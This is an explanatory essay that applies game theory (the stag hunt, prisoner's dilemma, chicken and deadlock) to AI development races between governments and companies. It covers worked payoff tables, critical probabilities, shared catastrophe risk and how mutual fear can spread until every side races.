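# AI racing and restraint as self-fulfilling expectations: the stag-hunt model

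## The stag hunt: why the same two rivals may race or hold back

In an AI race, rivals, usually states or companies, advance the capabilities of artificial intelligence as fast as they can, each partly because the other does. Sometimes each side wants to win and would hurry whatever the other did. But two rivals who would both rather go slower can end up in the same race if each expects the other to hurry. Each then speeds up to protect itself, which confirms the other's expectation. With the same aims, they could have held back together if each had expected the other to do so. The standard model of this situation in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the stag hunt.

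### From a hunting story to a game

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about early humans in the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*. A group sets out to catch a deer, and everyone knows they will succeed only if each man stays at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases it, caring little that his companions lose the deer. He leaves because he does not think ahead, not because he is afraid. Rousseau writes that people like him "hardly thought of the morrow".

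Later writers kept the stag hunt but changed the hunters' motive. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, by the political scientist Oye (1985), every hunter likes a share of the stag best. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the others eat nothing. So a hunter who suspects that someone else is about to leave has a good reason to leave first, even though he would have preferred to stay. Oye also points out that Rousseau meant the story to show that people could cooperate for as long as a common interest lasted, while Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, used it to show why states fail to cooperate.

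In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to the game. A hare is worth 3 to a hunter whatever the other one does, half of a successful stag hunt is worth 4, and hunting stag alone is worth nothing. A pessimist, who expects the other hunter to choose hare, will hunt hare too. So will a cautious person who thinks the other hunter is equally likely to choose stag or hare, because hunting stag is then worth only 2 on average. Some writers call this game the assurance game, and others call it a trust dilemma. Both names fit because the hunters both want to hunt stag together and lack only confidence in each other.

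### The payoff table

Now put two rivals in the hunters' place. Each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, between racing (pushing AI capabilities as fast as possible) and restraint (holding them to a slower pace that both sides are meant to keep). A convenient notation comes from the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), who in *Arms Races and Negotiations* modelled two countries deciding whether to build a new weapon. It needs three numbers:

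- *c* is what racing costs the side that races, in money or in anything else it gives up.
- *d* is the loss to a side that holds back while its rival races.
- *μ* (the Greek letter mu) is the advantage of being the only one to race.

The payoff from mutual restraint is set to zero. The example below uses *d* = 10, *c* = 4 and *μ* = 1, which are invented numbers in arbitrary units. Each cell gives the payoff to the side choosing the row.

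| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −*c* = −4 | *μ* − *c* = −3 |
| Hold back | −*d* = −10 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, restraint brings 0 and racing brings −3, so restraint is better. If the rival races, restraint brings −10 and racing −4, so racing is better. Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. This table has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. In general, restraint is the best response to restraint when *c* > *μ*, and racing is the best response to racing when *d* > *c*, so a table of this kind is a stag hunt when *d* > *c* > *μ*.

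Both sides prefer the equilibrium where both hold back, with a payoff of 0, to the one where both race, with a payoff of −4. But once they are racing, this shared preference isn't enough to make them stop, because a side that slows down alone goes from −4 to −10.

Analysts can easily leave a cell out of the payoff matrix. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), which also starts from the stag hunt, reprints a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. As Jervis remarks, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Without that cell, nobody can tell whether Britain could have held back as long as Russia did, or had to build whatever Russia did.

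### How much suspicion it takes

Rivals are rarely certain about each other. Suppose one side puts the chance that the other will race at *p*. Racing then brings −*c* with probability *p* and *μ* − *c* otherwise, which comes to (1 − *p*)*μ* − *c* on average. Restraint brings −*pd*. Racing is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*μ* − *c* > −*pd*,

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*c* − *μ*) / (*d* − *μ*).

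The fraction on the right is the critical probability, the chance of the rival racing above which a side prefers to race. In the example it is 3/9, or one in three. At a 20% chance, restraint costs 2 on average and racing costs 3.2, so the side holds back. At 40%, restraint costs 4 and racing 3.4, so it races. A government in that second position thinks its rival will probably hold back. It is not hostile, it has made no mistake in its sums, and it would take mutual restraint over every other outcome on the table. It races anyway. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each side races at random with a probability of exactly one third, but it is a knife edge: any small shift in belief tips both sides one way or the other.)

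Changing the payoffs changes the critical probability. If the loss from being left behind, *d*, falls from 10 to 5, the critical probability rises from one third to three quarters, and a side can tolerate much more suspicion before it races. If the lone racer's advantage grows from 1 to 3, it drops to one in seven. If the cost of racing rises from 4 to 7, it rises to two thirds. Jervis makes the same points in words and gives most weight to *d*: states that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if Russia got ahead for a while, and supporters expected catastrophe. They disagreed about the size of *d*, and could have done so while agreeing entirely about Russian intentions.

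When rivals in a stag hunt are unsure what the other will do, the sizes of the payoffs determine how much doubt a side can have and still do better by holding back. The order of the payoffs determines only that there are two equilibria. Oye writes that in a game played only once, the order of the payoffs matters in theory and their size does not. That is right when players are sure what the other will do or when one choice is always better, but a stag hunt under uncertainty meets neither condition.

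One way to compare the two equilibria is to ask which choice is better for a side that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. If racing is better, it is risk-dominant. This happens when the critical probability is below one half, which means 2*c* < *d* + *μ*. In the example, 8 is less than 11, so racing is risk-dominant, although both sides would be better off under mutual restraint. If the two sides have different costs, Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that the costs add up to less than *d* + *μ*. With costs of 4 and 6, the total is 10, so racing is still risk-dominant. The side with the higher cost would itself hold back at even odds, but its rival is more easily frightened into racing, and the rival's lower cost keeps the total below 11.

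Risk dominance measures how fragile restraint is, but it does not determine what people will do. Skyrms mentions experiments in which players hunted stag despite the risk.

### Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and deadlock

Small changes to the table produce quite different games. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists the formal payoff orders and calls chicken "snowdrift".

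Changing one number at a time in the running example produces the four games that matter here, and *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* gives the same payoff orders in general form.

| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0 | −3 | −4 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | +2 | −4 | −10 | Race |
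| Chicken | 0 | +2 | −4 | −2 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| Deadlock | 0 | +2 | +1 | −10 | Race |

Raising the lone racer's payoff in the stag hunt from −3 to +2, so that *μ* exceeds *c*, turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each side now does better by racing whatever its rival does, so beliefs about the rival no longer matter. Both race and get −4, though both would have preferred the 0 from mutual restraint. Even a side certain that its rival would hold back would race. Reassurance can therefore lead to mutual restraint in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

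If the +2 stays the same but the payoff for being left behind is −2 instead of −10, the game becomes chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and dare each other to swerve. Each side wants to race if the other will give way, but would rather give way than have both race. Baliga (2023), in *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, explains that aggression provokes more aggression in a stag hunt, while toughness deters it in chicken. If a government announces an enormous AI programme, a rival speeds up in a stag hunt but may back off in chicken. Advisers may therefore disagree about whether to look strong because they disagree about which game they are in.

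The prisoner's dilemma becomes deadlock if the payoff of mutual racing rises from −4 to +1. Each side now prefers a race to mutual restraint, perhaps because it values the products of fast AI development so highly that it wants to go at full speed even if its rival does too. The two sides have nothing to negotiate, because mutual restraint would leave both worse off in their own judgment.

Two rivals may race because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or a stag hunt that has gone wrong, and these look the same from outside. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts that scholars explain with them. Oye turned this warning into a rule that anyone who sees a conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the two sides missed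 a common interest. Whether AI competition fits the stag hunt is disputed, and the fact that rivals are racing cannot settle the question.

### What the two choices stand for, and what the table leaves out

A government can race by subsidising data centres, approving training runs of any size and pressing companies to release models sooner. It can hold back by capping the computing power used in a single training run, or by requiring models to pass safety tests before they go into use. A company can race by cutting tests short because a competitor is about to release something, and it can hold back by finishing them or by leaving a dangerous capability unbuilt. Both can hold back in these ways and still develop AI. A company that falls behind may lose its customers and investors, while a state may fear for its security. A government can also bind every company on its territory at once, which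 no company can do to its competitors.

Real choices are messier than the model's two options, because pace is a matter of degree. Rivals may also disagree about what counts as breaking a promise. Oye recalls that Washington and Moscow had markedly different ideas of what violated détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s. A company that delays a release while training a larger model in private could plausibly call itself restrained, and its competitors could just as plausibly disagree, though they might never find out about the training. States are also divided internally. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling weapons even when the cancellation responds to a step by the rival. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a side may trust its rival's present government and still fear the next one.

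The table also simplifies by applying *c* only to the side that races, although an accident with hastily built AI could harm both. Suppose a rival's racing exposes the other side to an extra loss of 5, whether or not that side also races. The entries under "rival races" then change from −4 and −10 to −9 and −15. Mutual racing is now much worse, but the gap between the two entries is the same, so the critical probability is still one third. Such a danger gives both sides more reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't make holding back alone any safer for either of them.

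More players make restraint harder. Suppose a company has four competitors, each with an independent 10% chance of racing, and a single racer would cause the full loss of 10. The company would comfortably hold back against one such competitor, but with four, the chance that at least one races is about 34%, just over the threshold, so it races. In a passage that Skyrms quotes, David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people can hardly do so.

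Repetition can work in the other direction, turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. The players choose between always defecting and cooperating until the other side defects. Two conditional cooperators now earn 7.5 each over the whole series, while a permanent defector who meets one earns only 7, so cooperation is the best response to cooperation. Two permanent defectors still earn 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets one earns 4, so each player still has reason to fear being the only one to cooperate. The critical probability in this repeated game is also one third.

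## Is AI competition a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma?

Writers who disagree about whether AI rivals can hold back mostly agree that mutual restraint is better than a mutual race, and that holding back alone is usually worse than racing together. They disagree about the payoff to a side that races while its rival holds back. The competition is a prisoner's dilemma if that payoff is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint, and a stag hunt if it is lower.

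### The case for the dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government worried enough about advanced AI to want a treaty would also see that arriving a few months late could leave it behind for good. Each side would then be tempted to break the treaty and race for a decisive lead. In 2026 Hunter Ash, a sceptic about AI safety concerns, contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which deter attack without being fired. He argued that a sufficiently powerful AI takes effect as soon as someone switches it on, so a side that held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, also from 2026, quotes both men at length to reject their conclusion.

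*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that accelerating looks best whatever rivals do. If they hold back, a side that accelerates may capture the whole market, and if they accelerate, a side that doesn't will become obsolete. Dasdan calls this plausible but concedes that it isn't established in general, because a proper comparison has to count each actor's risks as well as its gains. The argument is weakest in the case where rivals hold back, because it counts what a lone racer would gain but ignores the danger it would bring on itself.

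Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer a formal version in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do). In their model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (psi) is a positive number that measures rivalry. Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. A country that pauses to do more of it loses security if its rival keeps going, so both cut alignment to the minimum they can get away with. Catalini and his co-authors add that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a potential future one.

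That may well be how governments weigh the two. But the formula doesn't give a prisoner's dilemma for every positive ψ. Suppose restraint yields a capability of 1 and racing yields 3. If ψ is 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each side and mutual racing 1.5, so both prefer the race and the game is deadlock. If ψ is 2, the two outcomes are worth −1 and −3, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When ψ is below 1, mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint only if misaligned systems do harm, and the formula has no term for that harm. Adding one would also lower the payoff from racing alone, so racing might no longer be the best choice.

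### The case for the stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the racers' own premises make racing extremely dangerous. Those premises are that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, other nuclear powers would see a project to build it as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres before it was finished. If the builders lost control of the superintelligence, they would face something stronger than any army. If they kept control, the few people in charge would dominate their own country as well as others, which Katzke and Futerman think a democracy would be unlikely to survive. A state that races alone faces all of these dangers,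 so they affect its payoff in the disputed cell.

Their illustrative table gives each side 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the side it leaves behind gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is more than 89% sure that its rival will race. In another example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese success no better than losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. In both examples, restraint is the better choice if the rival is certain to hold back too, but in the second a much smaller chance that the rival will race is enough to justify racing.

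Katzke and Futerman also argue that monitoring could suffice even if it were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But the size of that difference isn't enough to show this, because it can grow without changing the critical probability, as the earlier example of a danger from the rival's racing showed. How much doubt a side can tolerate also depends on how much it loses by racing against a restrained rival and how much it loses by holding back against a racing one.

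The premise that the winner gains a decisive advantage is also open to challenge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that without one, losing is much less frightening because the other nations could jointly resist the winner and might catch up. This weakens both the argument for racing and Katzke and Futerman's reasons for thinking a race so dangerous. A prisoner's dilemma is most plausible when AI is valuable enough to make the race worth winning and controllable enough that the winner expects to survive.

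### A shared catastrophe in the payoff table

One table with invented numbers can show both cases. A lone winner gains 20, a side that falls behind loses 30, and each side in a contested race loses 5. If anyone races, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. If nobody races, there is no such risk.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −5 − 100*q* | 20 − 100*q* |
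| Hold back | −30 − 100*q* | 0 |

If the rival holds back, racing is better than restraint by 20 − 100*q*, so it is the better choice only when *q* is below 20%. If the rival races, racing is better by 25 whatever *q* is, because 100*q* is subtracted from both payoffs. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below 20% and a stag hunt when it is above 20%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game | Critical probability |
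|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10 | −15 | −40 | Prisoner's dilemma | None (always race) |
| 30% | −10 | −35 | −60 | Stag hunt | 29% |
| 60% | −40 | −65 | −90 | Stag hunt | 62% |

Between 20% and 45%, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Above 45%, restraint becomes risk-dominant. At exactly 45%, racing and restraint are each worth −37.5 to a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either.

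The loss from falling behind has no effect on the 20% threshold. Doubling it from 30 to 60 leaves that threshold where it was and moves the other from 45% to 75%. The fear of losing that Aschenbrenner and Ash describe therefore cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can make restraint much harder to sustain. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches the same result about the type of game in a similar model, where the threshold depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough for a stag hunt. Ash's 50% is right only if the two are equal in size. (That model also assumes that a catastrophe wipes out the winner's prize, which would lower the 20% threshold here to about 17%.)

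In other models too, danger can make restraint possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the US-Chinese race could create conditions for cooperation. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), players race when risk is low, may either race or keep to a safe pace when it is moderate, and keep to a safe pace when it is high.

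### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion: the size of a catastrophe that everyone would suffer has no effect on the decision to race. Two players are close to deploying AGI. It is worth *V* if it works safely, which happens with probability *π*, and deploying it costs *I*. If it fails, each player loses *D*. The player who deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are

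leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player wants to go first when the leader's payoff is higher. Both lines contain the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* > *I*, or

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

and *D* is nowhere in it. Take a winner-takes-all race (*S* = 0) with an 80% chance of success, a deployment cost of 10 and a catastrophe cost of 100. Each player wants to go first once AGI is worth more than 12.5. If the catastrophe cost rises to 1,000, the figure is still 12.5.

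When AGI is worth 20, the leader expects a payoff of −14 and the follower −20, yet a rational player still deploys. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5, the value at which a leader breaks even. If the loss is 1,000, its upper end rises to 262.5, so on Tan's account a worse catastrophe makes self-defeating races more common.

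The algebra is right, but it compares going first with going second, and somebody deploys in both cases. The players can also both hold back, which is worth 0 to each. If AGI is still worth 20, the catastrophe cost is still 100, and each player has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy, then deploying alone is worth −14, a mutual race −17 and holding back alone −20. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. A player should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 82% likely to try, or more than 98% likely if the catastrophe cost is 1,000. The cancelled catastrophe term matters again when mutual restraint would remove the risk.

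This also changes the meaning of the suicide region. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma at the region's upper end, where a lone deployer breaks even. Within the region, players race only because they fear each other. A larger catastrophe widens the region because AGI must then be worth more before a player gains by deploying against a restrained rival.

Tan states that the result assumes the race is already under way and the rival will accelerate by default. In a nuclear standoff, Tan notes, a player who waits survives, so the harm of a catastrophe still counts in the comparison and acts as a deterrent. A leader who could verify that its rival was unable to deploy for a long time would also weigh the danger again. The harm therefore cancels out for a side that is sure its rival will race.

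The case for racing against a rival who is already racing requires that a second racer add nothing to the danger. Suppose in the earlier table that one racer brings a 30% chance of catastrophe and two racers bring 60% because they hurry each other. Joining the race then yields −65 and staying out yields −60, so restraint is better even when the rival races.

The stag hunt has a matching weakness, since mutual restraint may not remove all the risk. A third country might carry on, or the two rivals might build the same systems later with no better idea of how to control them. If mutual restraint only cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 15%, it is worth −15 to each side while racing alone is worth −10, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. For the game to be a stag hunt in this example, restraint has to reduce the risk by more than 20 percentage points. The more developers there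 are outside an agreement, the stronger the case for Tan's pessimism.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race. In the table, a disaster that raised both sides' estimates of *q* from 10% to 30% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual restraint would become an equilibrium, but if both sides were already racing, neither would have a reason to stop alone. Tan's prediction could therefore be right, but for this reason rather than because the catastrophe cancels out.

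### What a pause is worth

The example sets mutual restraint at zero, as if a pause left everyone where they were. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat it as a slower and safer contest that somebody still wins. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and four variables determine what is best:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size.
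- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty measures how loosely a lead in capability translates into victory.

A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses gives up the extra speed and avoids this risk, and it may still win.

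When two equal rival states compete for a winner-takes-all prize under low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), the formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does, because a pausing state sometimes wins, and wins safely, which lowers the risk even when the other races.

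Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize both lower the costs at which pausing serves a state's self-interest. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, and cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9. In this model, pausing serves a state's self-interest whatever its rival does if costs are above the upper boundary, but only if it expects its rival to pause too when costs are between the two.

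The threshold of 1.6 is low compared with the one in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, where, at the same 15% risk, restraint becomes an equilibrium only if a catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Much of the difference arises because nobody in that essay's model gains anything when both sides hold back, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model two equal rivals each keep an even chance of winning safely. An agreement to develop advanced AI slowly should therefore be easier to sustain than an agreement never to build it.

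The same difference determines whether the leader or the laggard is harder to persuade to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is far enough ahead (a gap of 0.3, with the other settings as before) pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races if the cost of catastrophe is below about 3.9, hoping to overtake. They call this Subversion. In the essay's model, however, a side that expects to win may prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the risk is low, because pausing would give up its likely victory. A leader's willingness to hold back may well depend on whether the agreement lets it keep its lead.

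Estimates of the value of winning vary just as much. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that states care mainly about keeping what they have, so it values winning at no more than 1.5 times a state's position under cooperation. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state would then need about a 75% chance of winning for defection to make sense. The paper also notes that winning might be worth 2 to 10 times the cooperative position to a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. At 5 times, with the same risk of catastrophe, a 22% chance of winning would be enough if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero.

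Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are good evidence of worry but weaker evidence about the disputed cell of the payoff matrix, because a government can found a safety institute and still expect to gain from racing alone.

### When the two sides see different games

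Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find both games in one model in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downside of hurrying, and a coordination problem when it doesn't. They assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI and that both see the benefits and risks the same way. Roussel and colleagues also assume the downside is the same for both sides and leave differing beliefs to future work, though real rivals may differ a good deal.

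In the shared-catastrophe table, one country's low estimate of the risk is enough to rule out mutual restraint as an equilibrium. If country A puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and country B puts it at 30%, A is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever B does. B is in a stag hunt and would hold back if A did. But if B knows A's estimate, it expects A to race, and so it races too. By their own estimates, A then gets −15 and B gets −35, when mutual restraint would have given both 0.

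B need not be certain about A's view. If a worried A would hold back and an unworried A would race, B races once it thinks A more than 29% likely to be unworried. A might in fact share B's estimate of the danger, and B would still race. (Even small differences in the information behind two similar estimates can matter a great deal.)

Two sides that agree about the danger can still be in different games if they value the prize differently. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, but a lone win is worth 20 to A and 40 to B. Racing alone is then worth −10 to A and +10 to B, so B always races. A company and its government can also differ over how much they would lose in a catastrophe. A company that can lose no more than its own value might put the loss at 40, while its government puts it at 100. The company would then stay in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reached 50%, whereas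 its government would enter a stag hunt at a much lower risk.

The incentives also change when each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive to go first the "saviour premium", and sees it in remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose that in Tan's model AGI is worth 20, a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and each player gives itself an 80% chance of deploying safely but its rival only 60%. A player who holds back alone now loses 40 instead of 20, since the rival's system is more likely to fail, and the critical probability drops from 82% to 52%. The game is still a stag hunt, because a player who deploys alone still loses 14. But each player now has a second reason to fear the other's success, so concern about safety makes both quicker to race.

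These differences affect who needs persuading. In the first example, raising B's estimate of the danger from 30% to 60% would achieve nothing, because A would still race and racing would still be B's best reply. Raising A's estimate from 10% to 30% would make mutual restraint possible, provided B learned of the change. Where the prize is the obstacle, sharing it could also make mutual restraint possible. If B had to hand over half of its 40, racing alone would be worth −10 to B, as it is to A.

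## How fear of a few committed racers can make everyone race

In the last example, country B raced once it thought there was more than a 29% chance that country A was unworried about AI. Much smaller doubts can also lead B to race, because B may also fear that A is afraid of B, and that A suspects B is afraid too.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, asked whether such fears could reinforce each other even when both sides reason well. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined the idea that a small chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect as each side comes to fear what the other fears. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Perhaps neither man wants to shoot, but each might because he expects the other to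 shoot in self-defence.

In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A lone surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each side also has some chance of attacking without good reason, and both know exactly what that chance is. If it is 20% for each side, keeping the peace is worth 0.64 against a rival that intends to do the same, and attacking is worth 0.4. If it is 80%, keeping the peace is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both sides attack deliberately. This happens whenever the chance is above 50%. Below that, fear of attack doesn't add to the danger, because each side can work out that the other isn't frightened enough to strike first.

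Rational fear therefore led to either war or peace in Schelling's model, without a multiplier through which each side's fear adds to the other's. He could produce a multiplier by assuming that people are nervous, and that the more frightened they are, the more likely they are to shoot when they would rather not. He could also produce one by giving each side a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber. A government that grows more afraid of attack will then act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives its rival reason to act on weaker evidence too.

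### The security dilemma and the spiral

Jervis was concerned with arming as well as attack. In what he calls the security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Britain wanted a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a strong fleet of its own, Britain saw a weapon aimed at itself. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described how two states that want only security can drive each other into competition and hostility in this way, and he called this account the spiral model. (Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that the book never spelled out the elements of a spiral, which stunted later research.)

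The dilemma is worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought nobody ever could, since whether a weapon looks defensive or offensive depends on which end of it you see. Jervis agrees only in part. A fortress cannot occupy enemy territory, but anti-aircraft weapons, which seem just as defensive, covered Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. He adds that new transport links alarm a rival more when they have no commercial value, because only an army could want them. AI data centres have obvious commercial value, so building them need not alarm a rival, but it also reveals little about a government's intentions.

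Jervis blames much of the trouble on failures of empathy. A government that knows its own aims are peaceful assumes its rival knows this too, and so takes the rival's countermeasures as proof of aggression. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues. By that reasoning, Soviet fear of NATO was evidence of Soviet guilt.

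### Why would rational rivals race?

Misunderstanding can start a race, but it is less clear that a race needs it. If both sides know that they are in a stag hunt, and each knows that the other knows, nothing obvious stops them from holding back. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, says that Jervis does not really explain how rational states can spiral. If a government cannot tell whether a rival's build-up comes from greed or fear, it has learned nothing new and should not change its opinion of the rival.

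In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) models states that are unsure about two things: whether the rival is greedy or only wants security, and what the rival believes about them. An example with invented numbers shows why the second doubt matters. A thinks B is 20% likely to be greedy. A greedy B would certainly arm, while a security-seeking B would arm only if it were afraid of A, which A considers an even chance. A therefore expects B to arm with a probability of 60%, and B is greedy in a third of those cases. When A sees B arm, it should raise its estimate that B is greedy from 20% to 33%, so suspicion can grow without any bias or error. If A had been sure that every security-seeking B would be afraid, the estimate would have stayed at 20%, and if A had been sure that none would be, it would have risen to 100%.

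Kydd's states, however, come in a few distinct kinds. As Baliga and Sjöström note, his security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough, which in the first stag hunt example would mean less than one in three. In Baliga and Sjöström's own model, security seekers differ from one another, and they can have reason to arm however rare greedy states are.

### How the fear spreads

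In their model, both sides know *d* (the loss from holding back alone) and *μ* (the advantage of racing alone), but each knows only its own cost of racing, *c*. Any prestige or domestic support that racing brings lowers *c*. A committed racer is a government whose *c* is below *μ*. It gains by racing alone, so it races whatever its rival does. Every other government would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. Each side has a probability distribution for its rival's cost, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that the cost is *c* or less.

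By the earlier formula for the critical probability, a government that puts the chance of its rival racing at *p* will race when

*c* < *μ* + *p*(*d* − *μ*).

If a government would race at a given cost, it would also race at any lower cost. Each side's strategy is therefore a single cut-off cost, below which it races and above which it holds back.

If *d* = 10, *μ* = 1 and every cost from 0 to 8 is equally likely, one possible government in eight has a cost below 1 and is a committed racer. Facing a 12.5% chance of meeting a committed racer, a government with a cost of 2 loses 1.25 on average by holding back and 1.125 by racing, so it races too. By the formula, the new cut-off is 2.125, and 27% of possible governments are below it. Each side can work this out about the other, so each now has to allow for a 27% chance that the other will race.

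| Round of reasoning | Expected chance that the rival races | Cut-off cost | Share of possible governments that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Irrelevant to committed racers | 1.00 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 2.13 | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 3.39 | 42% |
| 3 | 42% | 4.81 | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 6.42 | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 8 (the highest possible) | 100% |

This can happen without either government seeing its rival do anything, because the rounds are steps in an argument that each side can work through before either moves. About 73% of possible governments would have held back if they had only committed racers to fear. They race because they also fear governments that would race out of fear.

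If committed racers are rarer, the argument takes more rounds but still leads to everyone racing. When *μ* is 0.1, only 1.25% of possible governments are committed racers, and the argument takes fourteen rounds instead of five. Both sides are then certain to race, even though there is a 97.5% chance that neither is a committed racer.

### The multiplier condition

Baliga and Sjöström's general result depends on what they call the multiplier condition:

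*F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

If a government with cost *c* expects every government with a lower cost to race, its expected loss from holding back is *F*(*c*)*d*, while racing costs it *c*. When the expected loss is at least as large as *c* at every level of cost, no government can safely hold back, so the fear spreads to all of them. Where the two are equal, the advantage of racing alone, *μ*, makes racing the better choice. In the example, *F*(*c*)*d* is 1.25*c*, so the condition holds throughout.

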